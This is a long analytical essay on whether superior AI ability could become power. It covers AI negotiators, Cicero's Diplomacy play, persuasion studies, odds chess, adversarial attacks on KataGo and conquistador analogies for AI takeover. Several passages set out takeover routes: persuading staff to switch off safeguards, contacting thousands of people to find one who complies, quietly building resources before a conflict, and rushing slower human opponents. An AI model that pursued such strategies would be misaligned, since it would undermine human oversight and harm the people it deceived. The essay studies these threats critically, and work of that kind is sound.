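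Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12–13% of that. One employee's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

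The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The sample was small, and the participants were volunteers who worked at an AI company. But if the result holds elsewhere, it weakens one defence people have against a better player, which is to notice that they are losing and change how they play. In matching pennies, for example, they can start tossing a coin. A buyer who pays $2.45 too much for a second-hand lamp may never find out, and so has no reason to look for a better agent.

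Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, and people with less money may have fewer models to choose from.

### Cicero's victories at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. They talk in private, promise each other support, and then all reveal their moves at once. They are free to break their promises. No player can do well without help, so the game tests both negotiation and tactics.

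In 2022 researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played the full game, including the conversations. It predicted every player's moves from the position on the board and the players' messages, then used those predictions to choose its own moves. A language model turned the plan into messages, such as an offer to support an ally's attack, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position. Cicero repeated this process as new messages arrived.

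Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%. This was a large edge, but a few people did better. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of talks, which suited a fast reasoner, and the other players didn't know they were facing a machine.

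Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero relied mainly on strategy to beat people, though many had taken its success as evidence that an AI system had learned to win by talking. They ran about two dozen new games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They translated messages into a formal notation for the moves being discussed, so that they could compare players' words with their actions. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading.

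Cicero is therefore better evidence for the value of prediction and planning than of persuasion. It predicted moves in a board game with fixed rules and a limited set of legal orders, which is more like chess than like a peace conference. Its weakness at persuasion reflects the language models of 2022, and newer models have done well in experiments on changing people's minds and raising donations.

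### High stakes and long relationships

None of these tests gave an AI negotiator a memory of its past opponents. The students met GPT-5 once per exercise, GPT-5.4 kept no memory of earlier rounds in Osaka, and the MIT agents bargained in one-off deals. A company's AI system could keep records of every negotiation with a supplier, but nobody knows how much that would add to GPT-5's lead on price.

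The stakes were also low. Participants in Osaka earned about 2,300 yen on average, including a fixed 500 yen fee, so refusing an insulting offer cost them little. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen and colleagues, 2011) tested much larger sums in India. One player proposed a split, and the other could only accept or refuse it. As the sums grew, refusals of low offers became rare. People's readiness to punish greed, which limits a tough negotiator in a low-stakes experiment, may therefore protect them less when a house or a livelihood is at stake. But people facing such decisions can take more time, hire a lawyer or consult an AI system of their own.

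The savings from a small edge add up when a company uses it often. A retailer that spends $1 billion a year with its suppliers would save $30 million if it could negotiate every price down by 3%, as Ben did with the piano. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire. Suppliers would have reason to respond, for example by opening with higher prices or looking for other customers.

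Reputation can cancel the gain. Suppose Ben buys and restores pianos for a living, each deal has a surplus of $300, and after every deal with a particular supplier there is a chance r that the supplier will deal with him again. If he gains g each time, his expected total from that supplier is

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

With an even split, g is $150. If 80% of suppliers come back each time, he can expect 150/0.2 = $750 in total. With a 60% share, g is $180, but if his toughness reduces the chance of another deal to 70%, he can expect only 180/0.3 = $600. The tougher approach earns him more only if the chance of another deal stays above 76%. An AI system that could predict which suppliers would put up with toughness might avoid this problem by being tough only with them.

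Speed offers another way to gain, because a fast negotiator can talk to many people at once and so improve its own walk-away option. Suppose 20 people are selling pianos like Ana's, and their lowest acceptable prices are spread at random between $900 and $1,200. If Ben's software makes them compete, the price should fall to about the second-lowest of those limits, which averages

900 + 300 × 2/21 ≈ $929

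At that point, the cheapest seller only has to undercut the next cheapest. Ben would pay $90 less than if he had GPT-5's bargaining skill but only one seller. A person could do the same by phone, though more slowly, and sellers with similar software could make buyers compete with each other.

The other side's alternatives matter even more. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who helped run the MIT competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. If no dealer wanted Ana's piano and she had to empty her flat by Friday, she might pay Ben to take it away, and he would need no special skill to get that deal. To put her in that position deliberately, he would have to buy out the dealers or scare them off, which takes money or power he must already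 have.

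## Can AI systems talk people into things that other people could not?

An AI system with no money, property or weapons might still get people to use theirs. It might, for example, talk a bank clerk into approving a transfer, or an engineer into leaving a safeguard switched off. To do this, it would have to predict how people would respond to an argument, a request or a lie.

AI systems can already change opinions in short text conversations more effectively than expert human persuaders. Getting someone to act against their own strong interest is much harder, and researchers can hardly test it.

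### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is based on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited through a website for paid study participants. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

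The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The group also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
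|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

A 13-point shift would move someone from 45, slightly against a policy, to 58, mildly in favour. Among people who began as opponents, 48% became supporters after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders did as well as the AI systems. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

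In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The AI system was about three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15 pence per person. Most of that difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI system.

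These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study received another £1 after four and a half months, and neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

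*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation, so AI systems may not be more persuasive than people in every setting.

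### When both sides have money at stake

People may change their opinion about a policy easily because they lose nothing if they are wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

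| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' did. But people still rejected the wrong answer more than half the time, and they would have chosen it about 30% of the time without any persuader.

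A second model, DeepSeek v3, misled people more often than the human persuaders did, but was not significantly better at steering them towards correct answers. Both models are now old, so their scores are better evidence of how people respond to persuasion than of what current systems can do.

### Facts, speed and tailoring

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the systems' checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

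The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five per conversation, but they did as well as a slowed-down AI system that made 12. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found that asking the AI system to be concise halved its word count and cut its claims by about a third without detectably weakening its effect. Preventing it from using evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply. Having some good evidence appears to matter, but it is less clear how much each additional fact adds.

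The contest's rules also favored speed, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A campaigner with a file of ready-made answers would probably trail the AI by a smaller margin.

Tailoring the message to the listener seems to matter much less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested several ways of giving models information about participants' attitudes and backgrounds. The gains in persuasion were small compared with those from using larger models or training them to persuade.

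The AI systems' advantage came largely from recalling relevant facts and writing them down quickly, and apparently little of it came from understanding the particular person unusually well. This weakens the link between persuasion and superior prediction. But a system can learn little about a stranger in a short chat, so these studies can't show what it could do after months of conversation.

Conversations with more factual claims weren't always more accurate. An AI system doesn't have to lie to be persuasive, and some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders. Others were far less accurate, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so people may not notice if an AI system lies to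 them.

### From a changed opinion to a ruinous decision

People risk very little by supporting a different housing policy or giving 21 pence to children. An AI system trying to gain power through people might need them to hand over their savings, betray an employer or ignore a dangerous warning. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest, and these results neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

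Changing what people think doesn't reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most action.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study compared conversations with the model to cards that gave one-sided arguments. The model made people significantly more likely than the cards did to stake a small bonus on an investment plan. It did not make them significantly more likely to donate a bonus to a political cause or to give one up for a trial of a food supplement. In the political conversations,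 the model used tactics such as guilt and fear more than three times as often when told to, but it was no more effective.

That experiment used invented charities, investment funds and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues write that it is not defensible to cause real harm in experiments on people. Researchers cannot ethically test how many people an AI system can talk into decisions that lose them their homes, so the evidence on such decisions has to come from actual crimes.

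Scammers can talk people into acting against their own interests. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams. A scammer contacts many people, drops those who seem poor or suspicious, and spends weeks or months befriending the rest. Victims then invest on a fake trading platform, and the scammer may let them withdraw some early "profits" to win their trust. Many lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars while believing that a friend is helping them get rich. An AI system could likewise get people to harm themselves by deceiving them about the consequences, without having to argue them out of their own interests.

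Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one a person and the other an AI system. The participants thought both were human. They trusted the AI system more, and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. The sample was tiny, and the experiment covered only the trust-building stages of a scam, not the last stage, in which victims lose their savings. Human scammers already succeed at that last stage, so AI may matter mainly because it can hold far more conversations.

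A scammer can also choose the victim. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 would do what an AI system wants. If it approaches 30,000 people, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95%

If an AI system needs one particular official, its chance of persuading that person is 0.01%. If it approaches thousands of people, thousands will also refuse, and any of them might report it. Such reports matter little to a criminal who expects some complaints, but they could ruin a plan that depends on secrecy. A plan that needs only an ordinary accomplice, such as someone to rent a building, is therefore much easier to carry out by persuasion than one that needs a particular general.

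### Repeated contact

In the quiz, Claude's success rate started about 13 percentage points above that of the human persuaders but fell by about one point per question, while theirs stayed the same. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently resisted one of these attempts, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. People who resisted a human persuader in the same way did not become significantly more resistant afterwards.

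Repeated contact can also build trust. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and volunteered more about themselves. A system with a good memory could use that information later. The quiz takers also had an easier task than most scam victims, because they often knew enough to recognise a wrong answer. Someone who sees false profits on a convincing website may not discover the deception until the money is gone.

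### Warnings and rival persuaders

Telling people they are talking to an AI system does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat about policy with a persuasive AI system. It shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When the label also said that the system was trying to persuade them, and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, but that requirement doesn't cover the system's purpose.

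A hostile system wouldn't reveal its purpose, so a general warning may be more useful. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people only that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI system would argue for made no significant difference.

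Warnings work better in some settings than in others. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that an AI system would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Suspicion may weaken the effect of strong evidence against a false theory less than it weakens the effect of a one-sided political argument. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers still chose a promoted product after a briefing and a "Sponsored" label, and the reduction of 5.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. However, these shoppers had little reason to resist, because choosing one product over a similar one made little difference to them.

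Most real persuaders also have rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems and people in separate conversations, so nobody argued the other side. If opposing effects cancelled out, an AI system facing an elite debater would keep 4.6 of its roughly 13 points. That could decide a close vote, but it would leave most opinions nearly where they started. The experiments don't show whether opposing effects cancel out, or whether a friend's warning would count for more than a stranger's.

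## How large a disadvantage in resources can superior skill overcome?

An AI system could use other people's resources by persuading them, but at first it might have little property, territory or physical reach of its own. Whether it could still win depends on how far skill can make up for having fewer resources. Chess offers a way to measure this, because the stronger player can give odds, which means starting the game with pieces missing.

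### Chess without a rook

Chess beginners learn to value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Everything a player starts with except the king adds up to 39 points, so a player who starts without a knight gives up 8% of the total, without a rook 13%, and without a queen 23%.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the best chess engines could not consistently beat people rated above 2000, the level of a strong club player, when the engine started with fewer pieces. Volunteers then adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) to play with this handicap, and by December 2025 their versions had played over a million games on the chess site Lichess.

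The table combines results from three posts. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who wrote it, runs the odds engines on his home computers. The other two posts are Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela starts without | Person's time for the game | Opponents | Result for Leela |
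|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players rated 2166 on average | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, with the person missing a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |
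| A queen | About a minute | Nakamura | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for beating Leela at queen-for-knight odds. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed, and only one other player came close to an even score.

The Jerusalem event is the best test of slow chess, because the players met at a club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 (71%) at rook odds. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition, so Leela performed at about 2321. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on one computer. Many of its opponents were teenagers whose official ratings probably lagged behind their real strength, so 2321 may be too low.

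The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela if it started without a rook, and a human rated about 2600 would be if it started without a knight. The best players are rated above 2800. If the rook estimate is right, a 2800 player should score about 91% against Leela in slow games at rook odds, though nobody has played that match.

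### Why the engine wins, and why time helps the person

With perfect play, a person with an extra rook would win every game of chess. But no known method guarantees that win, unlike in the ending with a king and rook against a lone king, so people have to find good moves themselves.

An ordinary chess engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it makes poor use of human mistakes. Suppose it is a queen down and has two possible moves. A solid move gives it a 2% chance of winning. The other move is a trap that loses at once if the person finds the only good reply. The person finds that reply just 30% of the time, and otherwise the engine has a 40% chance of winning. The trap therefore gives the engine a 28% chance of winning (0.7 × 0.4), but the engine will reject the trap because it loses to the best reply.

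With Joshi's method, Leela uses a brief search to estimate how likely the opponent is to choose each reply, then keeps those estimates fixed while it searches its own options more deeply. In tests at queen odds against a fixed opponent, the older method won 35% of games when it searched 800 positions per move but only 25% when it searched 20,000, because the replies it predicted from the opponent became stronger as it searched deeper. With the same increase in search, Joshi's method improved from 58% to 82%. It also raised Leela's rating against people online by about 150 Elo points. Extra computation helped only when the engine had a realistic model of its opponent, so odds chess is good evidence for the value of prediction.

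The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that creating and keeping tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves. Leela often gives up another pawn or two to do it. It also avoids exchanging pieces, since exchanges simplify the game. A toy calculation shows why this works. If a person has a chance p of making a serious error on each move, the chance of getting through n moves without one is (1 − p)ⁿ:

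| Chance of a serious error per move | No error in 40 moves | No error in 70 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 24% |
| 1% | 67% | 49% |
| 0.2% | 92% | 87% |

People who beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds took more than 70 moves on average. Exchanging pieces would shorten the game, and thinking longer would make errors rarer. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%.

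Having more time helped Leela's human opponents a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 against grandmasters in blitz but at 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem, about 600 points lower. Different opponents played in the two groups, which may account for some of the gap, but matches at knight odds also suggest that time matters. Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz. Joel Benjamin, a considerably lower-rated grandmaster, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game to play, according to Blass's post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

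If this carries over to other contests, people with more resources should try to slow a conflict down. A faster AI system would have a strong reason to rush them.

Leela can lose quickly, even to an inexperienced player, when its handicap is much larger. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one person who had played only about 15 normal games of chess describes playing the engine when it started without its knights and bishops, 31% of its army. They beat it after about nine attempts, which took 40 minutes in total. The post also suggests that online statistics may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning get bored and move on to smaller handicaps, and because people copy its fast pace.

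Even a player of Leela's strength needs most of its material. An AI system that began with a rented server and a bank account would have far less than 69% of its opponents' resources, and these results don't suggest that skill could overcome such a gap in a direct fight. Outside chess, though, the system could build up its resources before any direct fight, for example by earning money for months before anyone knew there was a contest.

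### The amateur and the Go program

In odds chess, the better player starts with fewer pieces and can still win. But in Go, some much weaker players have beaten a superhuman program on equal terms, and even after giving it a head start.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it learned only from its own moves. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

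The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually puts its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until one move before. These are the attacker's results against KataGo without special defences:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
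| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it examines 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most games when it examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker is otherwise terrible at Go. Tony Wang, who calls himself a novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. A stronger player on the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat anyone.

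Elo ratings can't represent a pattern in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. They summarise average results against ordinary opponents, and they imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. KataGo is superior in the positions that normally arise in games, but not in every situation an opponent can bring about. A decisive advantage has to hold whatever the opponent does, so an average score can't prove that a player has one.

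KataGo's developer explains the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it had little practice with rings because they seldom appear in such games. There are also many kinds of ring, differing in size, in what they enclose and in the state of the surrounding groups, and what KataGo learns about one kind doesn't carry over well to others.

### Three defences that failed

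KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and it soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
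| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attackers in the table used new versions of the ring.

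The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and training the one that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

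Volunteers have since trained stronger networks, most recently in April 2026. KataGo's update log has no mention of rings, so it isn't clear whether the newest versions are still vulnerable to them.

This is encouraging for people who face a stronger AI system, but they would need some of the same conditions. Wang and colleagues could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the copy they played against was frozen, so it couldn't learn from its defeats. People might have that kind of access to a system they had built, but they would be less likely to have it once the system was running on someone else's computers and changing. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had noticed the weakness before a computer search found it.

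People have blind spots too, and an AI system can search for those in the same way. Leela's traps at odds are an example.

### A few hundred Spaniards

Neither game has the features that matter most in a struggle for power, such as allies, deception and the chance to gather strength. Daniel Kokotajlo therefore turned to history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. On that view, the system would have to start with the power of a major state or grow much faster than everyone else.

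Kokotajlo offers three early 16th-century expeditions as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and the Aztec capital fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire with an even smaller force. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports for Portugal that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to modest advantages in technology and strategy, and argues that an AI system might need no more than that.

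The most obvious objection is that disease helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as the Spaniards' military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't have been essential, because it didn't help Afonso. But Afonso took trading ports, a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire, so the case without disease is also the one that looks least like a takeover.

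Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument, because with them Cortés did not have a small army. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520. He retook it the next year with new Indian allies after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Those allies numbered in the tens of thousands, and many came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after a civil war.

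Cortés recruited most of the army that defeated the Aztecs locally, which took skill, and after the victory he asserted Spanish authority over his allies as well. An AI system might also recruit people who hoped to use it against their rivals. But Cortés relied on a hatred of the Aztecs that existed before he came, and he couldn't have created it by being clever. I think his success shows that a small group can take control of resources that a divided society already has, but not that it can do without them.

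These cases are also a poor sample, because people remember the expeditions that won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would include such failures.

The Spaniards had steel, guns, ships and horses, but they were no better at thinking than the people they conquered. Their nearest equivalent to superior memory was experience, because Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for a generation, while the Aztecs had never met an army from overseas. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

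### Fighting opponents one at a time

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of why divisions among opponents matter so much. Suppose that two forces of sizes A and B shoot at each other, and that each soldier on the first side is a times as effective as some standard soldier, and each on the second side b times. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the number shooting at it:

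dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB². A side's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of its soldiers and to the square of their number. For 600 soldiers to beat 6,000, each would have to be more than 100 times as effective as an opponent.

If the 6,000 instead arrive in ten groups of 600, and the smaller force meets them one after another, the condition becomes

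a × 600² > 10 × b × 600²

and being a little over ten times as effective is enough. Real battles follow this model only loosely, and in a narrow street, where few can fight at once, numbers matter less. But it explains how better prediction could help a weak force without making it any stronger in a fight. A commander who knows where each group will be, and which ones will stay at home, can choose the order in which to meet them. That advantage is lost if the groups join up before the first battle.

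## Can people make up the difference by working together and using AI themselves?

Cortés won partly because his opponents never joined forces against him. Some sceptics about an AI takeover think that cooperation would protect people where the Aztecs had no such protection. A general can move ten thousand soldiers because they accept the general's rank, and a company can borrow money because courts will enforce the loan. Someone who knows better than the general what the soldiers should do still can't give the order. On this view, outwitting any one person would not be enough for an AI system that wanted power, because it would have to overcome a whole society, with its armies, courts, companies and habits of trust.

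### Knowledge in many heads

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) explained why a single planner, however clever, would struggle to run an economy. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which factory machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. This knowledge changes daily, and statistics omit it because they group together things that differ in important ways.

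Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to something else. Few of them need to know about the mine. An economy under attack could adjust in a similar way. If an AI system disabled a port, shippers would look for other routes without waiting for a government plan.

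Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI. A language model can read emails, repair logs and customer complaints, which no planner in 1945 could have turned into useful statistics. Copies of one AI system could also work in millions of offices at once and respond to prices as people do. Hayek was also describing how hard it is to run an economy well, and theft or sabotage requires much less knowledge. His argument applies more strongly to an AI system that had to keep power stations and chip factories running after the people who knew them had stopped cooperating.

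The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a related argument about learning in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He attributes humanity's success mainly to people's ability to learn from each other. To illustrate this, he imagines two populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius has a one in ten chance of coming up with a certain invention alone, and a Butterfly has a one in a thousand chance. But a Genius has only one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. If x is the share of the population that has the invention in the long run, then

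Geniuses: x = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5x), which gives x ≈ 18%

Butterflies: x = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5x)^10, which gives x ≈ 99.9%

The Geniuses are a hundred times more inventive, but most of them never get the invention. Barak and Edelman make the same point about Newton, who in their view achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer.

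### When people have AI tools too

Barak and Edelman also think that people facing a powerful AI system would have AI tools of their own, and that many takeover arguments wrongly compare such a system with unaided people. They therefore distinguish between short-term AI, whose work someone can judge when it is finished, and long-term AI, which pursues its own plans over years. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm that consists entirely of AI. Both firms would have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm would have to win through better strategy. Barak and Edelman expect extra ability to help least with strategy, because of the limits on long-range prediction.

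A takeover would therefore require powerful AI systems with long-term goals to be much better, in several important fields, than any AI without such goals. Otherwise, people could get equally good tools that had no long-term goals.

Barak and Edelman give two main reasons to expect good short-term tools. One is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. Similarly, a chief executive might follow reasoning from an AI adviser that they couldn't have come up with themselves.

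The other reason is that training can reward each small task separately. A language model that predicts the next word of its own text could make its job easier by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would be hard to predict, but after about ten, the rest would be easy. GPT-3 doesn't do this. Barak and Edelman attribute this to its training, which rewarded single predictions, so it never learned to accept a loss now for a gain later.

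Barak and Edelman wrote this in 2022. Tools are now harder to separate from planners, because companies sell coding agents that carry out whole assignments without supervision. Barak and Edelman also acknowledge that training on short tasks might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, although they expect this to be easier to avoid than the dangers of deliberately building one.

One reader of their essay objected that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, worry mostly about the next quarter. If the reader is right, people who kept to short-term tools might fall behind in science as well as strategy.

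### Are the cleverest people in charge?

Barak and Edelman's table of Swedish army test scores also covers smaller companies and earnings. The scores are in standard deviations above the average man's:

| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
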